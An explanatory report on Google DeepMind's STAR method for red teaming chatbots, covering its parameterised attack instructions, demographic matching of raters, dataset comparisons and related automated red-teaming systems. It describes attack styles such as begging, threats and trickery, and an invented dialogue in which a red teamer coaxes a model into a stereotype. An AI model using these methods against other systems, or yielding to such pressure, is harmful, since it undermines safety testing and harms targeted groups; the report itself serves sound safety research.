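# STAR: Google DeepMind's sociotechnical approach to red teaming language models

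## What STAR is and how a test runs

STAR (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming) is a method for finding where a large language model breaks its developer's safety rules. People write the attacks and judge the results, and the method closely controls who does each task. Twelve researchers at Google DeepMind and Google developed it. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran in January 2024 and produced 8,360 dialogues.

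Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its failures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to wargames in which US forces had some of their own people play the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Cybersecurity adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers took it from there. Weidinger and colleagues use the definition in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

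In the kind of red teaming STAR addresses, a red teamer talks with the model and tries to make it break a rule. An annotator later reads the dialogue and rates whether the model broke the rule. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same fixed questions to every model, a red teamer can react to the model's last answer and try a different approach.

There is little agreement on red teaming beyond that outline. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on the scope of such exercises, their structure or the criteria for assessing them.

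### What was going wrong

Red teamers who choose their own attacks tend to produce many similar ones. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, in which the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US and collected 38,961 attacks. The instructions told workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" on any topic. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting word, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed only the letter and the group. Most of the workers were paid a fixed sum per set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour if they worked quickly.

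The collection also had gaps. Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks on the models' ability to write programs, even though the training data included Python code. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and acknowledged that they did not know how loose the instructions should be. One alternative they mentioned was to ask people to work through a list of attack types. STAR comes much closer to that approach. It aims for coverage, meaning how much of the intended range of possible failures a set of attacks explores, and how evenly.

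Judging the attacks is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as a failure. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement on success was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly settle such disagreements by majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) explains that this can leave out minority perspectives (Díaz later co-wrote the STAR paper). It cites a study of tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. Such annotators are scarce on ordinary crowdwork platforms, so they will usually lose a majority vote.

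If one annotator in ten belongs to the group that a remark is about, three annotators drawn at random will include two or more members of that group only 2.8% of the time.

Discarding outvoted ratings matters more if they reflect real disagreement rather than mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only between "hateful" and "offensive", and annotators who chose different labels had often highlighted much the same words as evidence. The disagreements therefore look more like differences in judgment than careless reading. However, HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators, so the study cannot show that the outvoted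 ratings came from members of the groups under attack.

### What "sociotechnical" means here

The word "sociotechnical" comes from the social study of technology. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses it for systems that combine technical and social components, on the grounds that any technology needs both to work as intended. Its example is the mobile phone, which is useless without network companies, regulators and standards bodies.

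Their second example is a computer-generated score that some courts give judges for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. The software may come with a guarantee that, at given thresholds, the difference in treatment between races stays below some figure. But judges make the final decision, and they follow the score only some of the time. If they override it more often for one kind of defendant, the guarantee may not hold for their decisions, even though the software works as its makers promised. Testing whether the outcome is fair therefore requires studying the judges as well as the score.

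Weidinger and colleagues apply this to red teaming. A figure such as "the model broke the rule in 40% of attacks" depends on the model, but also on who attacked it, who rated the results, and what the raters considered a stereotype. STAR therefore treats the choice of attackers and raters as part of the measurement method.

Other writers use "sociotechnical" more broadly. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners and argue that choices about prompts, categories and metrics help construct the harms that red teaming finds. Gillespie and colleagues ask whose values the tests embody and what conditions the testers work under. STAR takes up part of this agenda by changing who writes the prompts and who judges the responses, but the rules still come from the developer's own content safety policy.

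### Lived experience as expertise

STAR uses medical professionals and fact-checkers as annotators for rules that concern medicine or matters of public fact. Weidinger and colleagues extend the same logic to hate speech and stereotypes. They argue that someone who has lived as a member of a group has relevant expertise on whether a remark is hateful or demeaning towards that group. STAR therefore uses demographic matching, which assigns a dialogue about a demographic group to raters who belong to it.

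There are two claims in this. The first, about knowledge, is that members of a group have met the tropes about it before and should recognise them sooner. The second, about standing, is that the people who bear the harm arguably have the better right to say whether it is one, even if an outsider is just as perceptive. The comparison with doctors supports the first claim more than the second. A doctor's opinion that some advice is dangerous can be checked against independent evidence, but there is no comparable check on the opinion that a sentence demeans a group, so the argument there depends more on standing.

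Another objection is that members of a group do not all think alike. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, warns that comparing a group's members with outsiders hides the differences among those members. The objection applies to any scheme that treats one member's rating as the whole group's view. STAR is less vulnerable to it because two people rate each dialogue and the procedure has a step for handling their disagreements.

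### The procedure

A test begins with parameterised instructions. These come from a template whose slots the system fills separately for each dialogue, so that one red teamer's task differs from the next one's. There are up to five slots:

1. **Rule.** One prohibition from the content safety policy, reworded for lay readers.
2. **Adversariality.** Low, medium or high. At the high setting red teamers may use any means they can think of, including begging, threats and trickery.
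3. **Use case.** What the red teamer pretends to want from the model, such as information or entertainment.
4. **Topic.** The red teamer picks this freely, but has to commit to it before the dialogue starts. Anyone short of ideas can get a random suggestion from a public list.
5. **Target group.** This slot appears only with the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. It can hold one of four race labels (Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latin, White), one of three gender labels (female, male, non-binary), or an intersection, meaning a combination of two labels such as Black and female. The study combined the four race labels with female and male only, which makes 15 possible targets in all.

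Combining the slots at random spreads the attacks out and lets analysts compare the effects of different settings afterwards. The red teamer's attention limits the number of slots, since each one is another thing to keep in mind while typing. Weidinger and colleagues concede that specialist red teamers may find the format a hindrance, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as a starting point.

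The red teamer then converses with the model in writing. The instructions encourage 10 to 15 turns, but the red teamer decides when to stop. Immediately afterwards, the red teamer makes a first assessment, which the paper calls pre-annotation, recording whether the model broke the assigned rule, whether it broke any other, and which demographic groups came up. The list of groups is longer at this stage and includes disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, so a dialogue aimed at one group can still yield information about another.

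For attacks on a demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues planned for members of the group to write half and outsiders to write the other half. They reasoned that members might know the stereotypes about themselves better and so write attacks closer to those of a real malicious user. The even split made it possible to test this.

Next, two annotators read the dialogue independently. Each uses a four-point scale to rate whether the chatbot broke the rule: definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not. The form includes a reminder to judge the chatbot and ignore whether the user broke the rule. Each annotator also writes a short explanation, ideally three to five sentences, which may cite feelings, personal beliefs or lived experience as well as facts. They can tick a box to mark a rating as unsure. Matching applies at this stage but was incomplete in practice, with out-group annotators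 rating 38% of the dialogues that targeted a group.

If the two ratings differ by two or more steps, the dialogue goes to an arbitrator. This third rater, matched in the same way, reads the dialogue and both written explanations, then rates the dialogue on the same scale and explains why. The annotators never learn the outcome, and all three ratings stay in the record.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that red teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations, while some researchers would rather leave disagreement on subjective questions unresolved. STAR uses arbitration as a compromise between the two.

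Because ratings must be at least two steps apart on the four-point scale to trigger arbitration, some disagreements about whether a rule was broken never reach an arbitrator. This happens when one annotator chooses "probably broke" and the other "probably didn't", which are only one step apart. The other three pairs of ratings that disagree about whether the rule was broken all go to arbitration, and in each of them at least one annotator has chosen an end of the scale.

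### One dialogue from start to finish

In an example invented for this report, a red teamer receives instructions to use a medium level of adversariality, pretend to be looking for entertainment, target Asian women, and make the chatbot break the rule against discriminatory stereotypes. The red teamer chooses office life as the topic.

The red teamer asks for a comic sketch about a new colleague, an Asian woman, at an accounting firm. The model writes a harmless one. Over the next few turns, the red teamer complains that the character is bland and asks for someone "more typical". The model rewrites her around a single flattering trait from a familiar stereotype of Asian women, then adds a line about how people differ. The red teamer stops there, records that the model probably broke the rule, and notes that the dialogue mentioned race and gender.

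Two Asian women annotate it. One rates it "definitely broke" because a compliment can also be a stereotype, and the model used this one in response to the word "typical". The other rates it "probably didn't" because the sketch is fiction, the portrait is friendly and the model added a caveat. Their ratings are two steps apart, so a third Asian woman arbitrates. She rates it "probably broke". She accepts that fiction can contain stereotyped characters without promoting the stereotype, but she thinks that here the model itself equated "typical" with the trait, and that a caveat at the end does not undo that.

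The record now holds three ratings and three reasons, along with the red teamer's own assessment. If the first annotator had been a little less sure and chosen "probably broke", the dialogue would not have gone to arbitration, and the data would have included it with one rating each way. All three raters belong to the target group, so a simple comparison of group members with outsiders would hide their disagreement.

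### The January 2024 study

The study had 313 participants, many of whom did more than one job, though nobody saw the same dialogue twice. Weidinger and colleagues give two different counts of how many people did each job. One passage lists 227 red teamers and 308 annotators and arbitrators, while another lists 286 people who red teamed and 225 who annotated. They probably swapped the second pair of figures, since 225 red teamers and 286 annotators would be close to the first pair.

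Dialogues averaged 16.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Red teaming took 1,614 hours for 8,360 dialogues, or about 12 minutes per dialogue. Annotation took 1,622 hours, about the same per dialogue, but at least two people annotated each one. Each annotator therefore had less than six minutes on average to read about sixteen turns, choose a rating and explain it. Red teaming and annotation together took about 23 minutes of paid work per dialogue.

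Matching also requires enough participants from each group. Of the participants, 55.3% described themselves as White, 24.3% as Black or African American, 12.8% as Hispanic and 7.3% as Asian; 56.2% were female, 29.7% male and 1.9% (six people) non-binary. Recruitment fell short of its targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so ratings of attacks against those groups come from only a few people.

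The scope was narrow in other ways. Every dialogue was in English and every participant lived in the United States, which Weidinger and colleagues attribute to logistics. They tested one proprietary model, which they do not name. Race and gender were the only targeted labels. They list the broad areas of the content policy but print only two of its specific rules, one against content that promotes or encourages hatred and one against content that may have unfair or adverse impacts on people. Participants worked from reworded versions of the rules, and the sample forms show only a few of those. Outsiders can therefore follow the procedure but cannot check most ratings against the wording the raters saw.

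Participants earned at least the living wage for their location, and pay depended on time spent. Paying for time removes the reward for speed that had encouraged template attacks in the Anthropic study. An ethics committee approved the work, and the tasks included rest breaks and chances to opt out. The instructions warned red teamers that they might feel uncomfortable and promised that nobody would attribute their words to them.

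These provisions matter more in STAR than in most red teaming, because demographic matching deliberately sends hateful material to the people it is about. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend drawing annotators from targeted communities, but ask at a minimum for fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, mental-health support, and care over who speaks for a community. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to elaborate on their own marginalisation can easily become transactional. About a third of participants in the STAR study reported anxiety. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged their red teamers to pick topics within their own tolerance for risk. STAR instead assigns the rule and the target group to get its coverage, though participants can decline an assignment they find too much.

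## Does STAR steer attacks where intended? Evidence from comparing dialogues

STAR assigns each red teamer a rule, and sometimes a target group, to direct attacks where the developer wants them. To check whether this worked, Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR dialogues with three other collections. The first is the set of attacks that Anthropic gathered in 2022 under loose instructions. The second comes from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where participants held 17,469 conversations across 21 challenges, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The third consists of conversations from 2023 that users flagged because a proprietary model behaved badly, which gives a rough idea of what goes wrong outside tests.

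### How the comparison works

Weidinger and colleagues randomly sampled up to 4,000 dialogues from each collection, nearly 15,000 in all. That was too many to compare by reading, so they used software to place similar dialogues near each other on a map. A model called Gecko turned each dialogue into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A technique called UMAP then reduced the embeddings to a two-dimensional map. UMAP links each dialogue to its nearest neighbours (five, in this case) and arranges the map to try to keep neighbours together, though some distortion is unavoidable.

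A clustering procedure then divided the map into 20 clusters. It starts with each dialogue as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters, until 20 remain. Two reviewers independently labeled each cluster, and a third helped settle the two cases where they disagreed. Weidinger and colleagues chose 20 because people could still inspect that many by hand, and they fixed all the settings in advance so that they could not pick the map that made their results look best.

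The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Collection | Dialogues | Largest clusters | Share in the three clusters on race, gender and hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 3,976 | Gender and race bias (25%); racism (16%); medicine and wellness (14%) | 51% |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | Help with malicious acts (21%); creative writing and sexual content (16%); crime (15%) | 15% |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | AI training and refusals (18%); personal and financial data (13%); passwords and security (12%) | 7% |
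| User-flagged | 3,165 | Advice and recommendations (30%); image analysis and software (13%); AI training and refusals (11%) | 6% |

The last column is the best evidence that steering works. Half of the STAR dialogues fall in the clusters that match STAR's two demographic rules, more than three times the share in any other collection. Medicine, which STAR's rules also cover, accounts for 14% of STAR dialogues and about 4% of those in each other collection.

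Participants instructed to attack demographic groups did so. This is unsurprising, but it is some evidence that STAR steers attacks as intended, because participants chose their own topics and the long dialogues left plenty of room to drift. A stricter test would compare the mix of attacks participants made with the mix they were instructed to make. Weidinger and colleagues do not report what share of the instructions concerned hate speech or stereotypes, so the observed 51% could be above or below what they intended.

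The researchers report a sufficiently even spread of attacks across the target groups, except for the three where recruitment fell short. The template can request every group equally often, but because raters are matched to the group, the supply of raters limits how many of those dialogues a team can use.

### Is the coverage broader?

Weidinger and colleagues also make a stronger claim about coverage, but they state it inconsistently. In the abstract they credit STAR with "improved coverage of the risk surface", but in the caption to the map they describe "similar coverage and clustering" to the other approaches. In the discussion they argue that open-ended instructions are no broader than STAR's, and that STAR gives more control without more clustering.

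They base these statements largely on looking at the map. The cluster counts allow a firmer check through the effective number of clusters. It is calculated by squaring each cluster's share of a collection, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. A collection spread evenly over ten clusters scores 10, and one entirely in a single cluster scores 1.

Weidinger and colleagues did not make this calculation, but applying it to their counts gives about 7.4 for STAR, 8.3 for Anthropic and 10.3 for DEF CON. STAR is therefore the most concentrated of the three red-teaming collections, which fits "similar" better than "improved".

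The scores depend on where the clustering procedure set the boundaries between clusters. If the three clusters on race, gender and hate are counted as one theme, and the three on crime, malicious requests and drugs as another, the scores become 3.3, 3.8 and 9.7, but their order stays the same.

A low score is not necessarily a fault, because coverage concerns the range of failures a team intends to find. A team studying stereotypes gains nothing from questions about mathematics, which make up 9% of the DEF CON sample. The counts support the claim that STAR targets attacks deliberately, but not that it explores more of the space than other methods.

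The results also do not show that loose instructions produce broad results, because the collection with the widest spread, from DEF CON, came from participants working on 21 set topics. OODA Loop's *findings from the defcon31 ai village inaugural generative ai red team challenge* describes these as "ranging from cybersecurity hacks to misinformation". Weidinger and colleagues treat the contest as comparatively open-ended and describe its clusters as falling outside the key intended areas, but a contest that set cybersecurity challenges would be expected to produce a cluster about passwords. A simpler explanation is that DEF CON's results were broad because its list of assignments was long and varied, while STAR's were concentrated because its list emphasised two demographic rules.

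### What else differs between the collections

The datasets differ in more than their instructions. They were collected in different years and from different models, including eight in the DEF CON contest alone. Most Anthropic conversations lasted one to four turns, far fewer than STAR's. Each embedding covers the model's replies as well as the attacker's messages, so dialogues with a model that often refuses in the same words will look alike, whatever the attacker tried. The label of the largest DEF CON cluster partly reflects refusals. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem of style and say that the comparison relies on existing datasets rather than controlled variation.

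None of the red-teaming collections closely resembles the user-flagged one. The three largest clusters of flagged conversations make up 55% of that collection, but only 2% of STAR's dialogues, 4% of Anthropic's and 18% of DEF CON's. Some of this gap is probably harmless, since users may flag bad code or poor recommendations, which are not the target of a safety exercise. Part of it may come from limits on the task, such as STAR participants being unable to upload documents. Even so, a red team that reaches all its targets may miss much of what users complain about.

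A controlled test would have one group of people attack the same model in the same week, half with loose instructions and half with parameterised ones. The closest available experiment uses AI attackers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of instructions from real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and kept the attacking model, the method and the judge fixed. They ran 22,500 attacks on five models and concluded that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model.

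More specific instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. Attacks worked 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad type of harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. For two of the three types of harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The experiment measured success rather than breadth, and Feffer and colleagues warn that simulations cannot replace studies with people. But the results suggest that a model's low failure rate under narrow instructions like STAR's could be partly due to the instructions.

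### What random combination makes possible

Filling the slots at random is useful even without the other collections, because it makes the study a factorial experiment, one that varies several things at once. An analyst can compare all the high-adversariality dialogues with all the low ones to learn whether high adversariality leads to more rule violations. Each target group and use case makes up roughly the same share of both sets, so these should not distort the result. The analyst can use the same dialogues to compare target groups. Topic is an exception, because a topic that seems to cause many failures may simply be a favourite of skilled attackers.

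The savings shrink when someone wants to study combinations. STAR's 15 target groups and three levels of adversariality make 45 cells. Suppose the true failure rate is 45% in one cell and 39% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about this many independent ratings:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

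Filling all 45 cells to that level would take nearly 48,000 ratings. Even if all 8,360 STAR dialogues had targeted a demographic group, each cell would hold about 186, enough to detect only gaps of 14 percentage points or more with the same reliability. Pooling the adversariality levels would give about 557 dialogues per group and lower the smallest detectable gap to 8 points. Comparing the three adversariality levels across all groups would lower it to under 4. A second rating of each dialogue helps less than a second dialogue would, because both raters respond to the same text.

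Weidinger and colleagues kept the number of intersections small for this reason. They note that a new slot may not require more dialogues if it does not interact with the others, but a team often cannot know beforehand whether it will.

### The finding on intersections

Weidinger and colleagues first fitted a statistical model in which race and gender each have a separate effect on the chance that the chatbot fails. The fit improved significantly when they allowed particular combinations of race and gender to have an extra effect (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). So knowing how the chatbot treats Black people and how it treats women is not enough to predict how it treats Black women.

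Tests on single labels showed no significant differences between races or between genders, so they would have missed this. This is a good argument for including intersections in the template.

It is less clear which groups fare worse. The two p-values indicate that some combinations differ from what the separate effects predict, but not which ones. In the results section, Weidinger and colleagues describe exploratory tests in which the chatbot produced more hate and stereotypes about some groups of non-White women but not others. In the discussion, they say more broadly that the chatbot stereotypes women of colour more than white men. The narrower claim is safer, because they do not name the groups or report their failure rates, and exploratory tests easily produce false positives. Eight intersections allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and one or two of these would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

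Matching also makes the results harder to interpret, because Asian women mostly rate the dialogues about Asian women, Black men mostly rate those about Black men, and so on. If one group of raters is stricter than another, the chatbot will appear to treat that group worse. Distinguishing stricter rating from worse treatment would require the same raters to judge dialogues about several groups. The study did collect some mismatched ratings, but Weidinger and colleagues do not report using them to check this result.

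### What another team could repeat

Weidinger and colleagues present STAR as a step towards reproducible red teaming. Another team could copy the procedure, because the paper includes a complete sample of the instructions, the demographic labels, the rating form and the threshold for arbitration. This is fairly open by the standards of the field. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, they found some reports that did not describe the instructions.

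STAR's results are hard to check against another team's because Google DeepMind did not disclose its rules, name the model or release the dialogues. Anthropic released its attacks, which is partly why the comparison was possible. A second team using STAR would have to write its own rules and choose its own model. If it then found a failure rate of 20% where Google had found 40%, nobody could tell whether the model was safer, the rules were looser or the raters were more lenient. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot publish their instructions at least describe them along 13 dimensions, such as length, specificity and whether they define the harm. Those descriptions would make it easier to compare exercises.

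### Structured attacks without human attackers

STAR borrowed the idea of parameterised instructions from automated red teaming, in which AI models write the attacks and often judge the results. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) had a language model list harmful activities, text formats and world regions, then write prompts that combined them. In a demonstration with 3,269 prompts, 38% mentioned a listed activity and 41% a listed region, compared with 3% and 2% of Anthropic's attacks.

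AART's comparison has the same weakness as STAR's. The keywords came from AART's own lists, so a dataset made for another purpose was bound to score low. The result still matters in practice, because some practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues repurpose existing datasets for red teaming, and an old dataset may barely cover the risks of a new product. Filling slots also did not guarantee balance. Five regions accounted for more than half of the regional mentions in AART's prompts, and 13 text formats appeared only once each.

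Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built coverage into the search for attacks. Their system keeps one prompt for each combination of ten types of risk and ten styles of attack. It repeatedly rewrites a prompt from one combination to suit another, and keeps the new version if a judging model rates the answer it draws as more unsafe. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded against two small Llama models. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores many prompts per combination and produced about 100 times as many distinct prompts.

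Without such a structure, automated attackers can settle into a narrow range of attacks, as crowdworkers do. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and rewarded it only for successful attacks. In three runs, its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the variety among its attacks on the same goal fell to about 62% of the starting level. The test covered only 26 goals and one attacking model, but the pattern resembles the template attacks in the Anthropic collection.

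Newer systems that test AI agents often count coverage directly, as *AutoPI* (2026) describes, though Google has published no coverage figures for its own Gemini 4 pipeline. Within its first 500 successful attacks, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reached all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies. It also reached more than 95 of the 108 category-strategy pairs in one attack setting and more than 65 in the other. Each success cost ten cents or less to generate, whereas every STAR dialogue takes paid human time, whether or not the attack succeeds. People can no longer compete on cost or on filling a predefined grid, but a grid contains only the categories that someone thought to include. Ganguli and colleagues found that reviewers often chose "Other" when sorting a sample of Anthropic's attacks into 20 types, and they suggested combining a list with free exploration.

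Success rates from these systems are hard to compare. RainbowPlus averaged 81% in its developers' own tests on 12 models, but only 15% as the baseline in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which tested six mostly different models. *PersonaTeaming* added personas to RainbowPlus, so that the attacking model writes as a particular kind of person. Automatically generated expert personas raised success to 22% and the diversity score from 0.59 to 0.63. Personas of ordinary users raised diversity further, to 0.67, but success barely changed. The diversity score measures how few words the prompts share, so two prompts can count as diverse even when both target the same harm.

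Some automated work also involves people in defining harm. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, draws on philosophers, legal scholars and a survey of 250 lay users to define its categories, then uses AI models for the attacking and judging.

Personas come closest to what STAR's participants are meant to contribute, but they are a weak substitute for lived experience. Deng and colleagues found some of the generated personas stereotypical. They also had 11 practitioners try the system, and one said most of its prompts seemed to come from outsiders describing a group rather than from its members.

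## Does it matter who judges? Evidence from matched and unmatched raters

To test whether demographic matching changes the results, Weidinger and colleagues had people outside the targeted group rate some of the dialogues. In-group members alone rated 59% of the hate speech and stereotype dialogues, out-group members alone rated 24%, and both rated the other 17%.

The table shows how often each set of raters judged that the chatbot had "definitely" or "probably" broken the rule.

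| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Chance would rarely produce a gap between matched and unmatched raters as large as the one for hate speech, but it could easily produce the one for stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that matching made raters more sensitive to both.

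Matching could still make a difference for stereotypes. A 3-point gap with a p-value of 0.37 implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3.5 to +9.5 points, a range that includes the 9-point gap for hate speech.

### How large is the difference?

The paper reports that outsiders found a violation across both rules 30% of the time in the text, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix table. All three figures appear in the version that Weidinger and colleagues finished on 23 October 2024. The combined gap between outsiders and matched raters is 15, 6 or 7 points, depending on which figure is right.

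The 30% is probably a typing error for 39%. But the 39% in the table is odd too, because a pooled average has to fall between the rates for the two rules, and 39% is below both (41% and 41%). The appendix has the same problem, with 38% overall against 40% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. Perhaps the combined row uses a different set of dialogues or some weighting, but the paper does not explain it. Simple pooling would put outsiders at about 41% and the combined gap at about 4 points. The separate figures for each rule are safer to rely on, and they rule out a gap anywhere near 15 points.

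The p-values also call for some caution. About 286 people rated 8,360 dialogues, and each dialogue got at least two ratings, so the average person gave nearly 60. Some people are stricter than others, so ratings by the same person are not independent. The only tests Weidinger and colleagues name for this comparison are simple ones that assume independence. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which the STAR paper cites, had already warned that this kind of dependence confounds simpler methods. It used multilevel models, which estimate each rater's general strictness separately, on 1,340 chatbot conversations with 60 to 104 raters each.

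Suppose each person rated 20 of the hate and stereotype dialogues, and 5% of the variation in ratings came from differences in how strict the raters were. The variance of each group's average would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what a simple test assumes, and a p-value of 0.01 would become about 0.065. The correction would be smaller if the same people served as in-group raters for some dialogues and as outsiders for others, because their strictness would affect both groups' averages.

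The two kinds of rater also mostly judged different dialogues. If outsiders happened to get milder ones, they would look more lenient than they are. Restricting the analysis to the 17% of dialogues that both kinds of rater saw would remove this problem but leave a much smaller sample.

### What the raters noticed

Weidinger and colleagues also read a random sample of dialogues and the raters' written reasons. In-group members more often found a violation when the dialogue only alluded to the group or the stereotype was flattering. Outsiders were more likely to accept a refusal or disclaimer as evidence that the chatbot had followed the rule. This fits the idea that members recognise material that outsiders overlook.

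However, outsiders were more likely than matched raters to find a violation when the user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to object, even if it never endorsed the remark. So the two groups seem to differ in what they count as a violation, as well as in how readily they find one.

Much of the disagreement had little to do with identity. One rater defended a story about violence against enslaved people because it described the acts without encouraging them. Another defended as true a statement that most Hispanic people are Roman Catholic. Raters also disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and about who is to blame when an attacker eventually tricks a chatbot that behaved well at first. The rule doesn't settle these cases. A developer could settle many of them by stating how the rule applies to fiction, which might improve agreement more cheaply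 than recruiting different raters.

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar influence of instructions in 5,372 comments on AI-generated images. The guidelines affected both which images people flagged and how they justified flagging them. Comments were optional in that study, and a third of the 637 annotators left none. In STAR, raters are asked to give a reason with every rating, so the written record depends less on the raters who comment most.

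### Do other studies find the same gap?

The main forerunner is DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations with many safety ratings each. *DICES Dataset* (2023) recorded detailed demographic information about the raters so that analysts could see how judgments varied within and between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* found strong combined effects of raters' race and gender. But both papers concern who finds a conversation unsafe in general, while matching depends on whether people judge differently when their own group is the target.

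Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, tested directly whether members of a group judge posts about it differently from outsiders, using a stronger design than STAR's. They had three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rate each of the same 6,822 posts, which covered eight groups. The 828 annotators rated how toxic each post would be to the group it targeted. In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts.

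The gap mostly ran in the opposite direction to STAR's. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. The exception was posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Unlike STAR's raters, these annotators judged short machine-generated posts, some with invented replies around them, and were not applying a developer's rule. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that in-group raters are generally more sensitive. It also suggests that STAR's average across 15 target groups could conceal groups for which the gap runs the other way.

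Google researchers compared demographic groups on a larger scale in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. A randomly chosen rating from a woman was higher than one from a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters the figure was 0.57, the largest difference between ethnic groups. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters estimated how harmful *others* would find the image.

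Small differences of this kind can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, they found between 24 and 28 such images among the 450 that concerned bias, or about 6%. They had chosen images on which earlier raters were split, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

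Other studies find that demographics explain very little. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets, where women are the obvious in-group. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained variation together. Women and men did not differ significantly in their labels, though ethnic groups did.

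Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual people's ratings in five datasets, one of them from DICES. The data held 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the model's input improved its predictions somewhat, but adding the rater's identity improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no benefit. The improvement for raters who were in it came mainly from those with unusual demographic profiles, which effectively identified them.

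This is less damaging to STAR than it may appear, because a real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individual ratings. STAR's result for hate speech was 50% against 41%. With equal numbers of raters in each group, group membership would account for only 0.8% of the variance in yes-or-no ratings. A developer could reasonably care about a 9-point difference in the measured failure rate, even though it would barely help predict how the next rater will rate the content. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, whereas most of their data was more general.

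The question is not settled even for prediction. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that demographics contribute substantially when a model uses rich combinations of attributes, whereas earlier work tested one attribute at a time. All these results count against treating one matched rater as representative of the group.

### Sensitivity, accuracy and legitimacy

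If in-group raters flag more dialogues, they are more sensitive, but they are more accurate only if the extra dialogues really broke the rule. A rater who flagged everything would catch every violation without separating violations from acceptable dialogues. STAR has no independent standard for hate speech, so its figures cannot show whether in-group raters notice more or have a lower threshold for flagging. The written reasons give some support to the first explanation, since they mention allusions that a person can miss, but they come from an informal reading of a sample.

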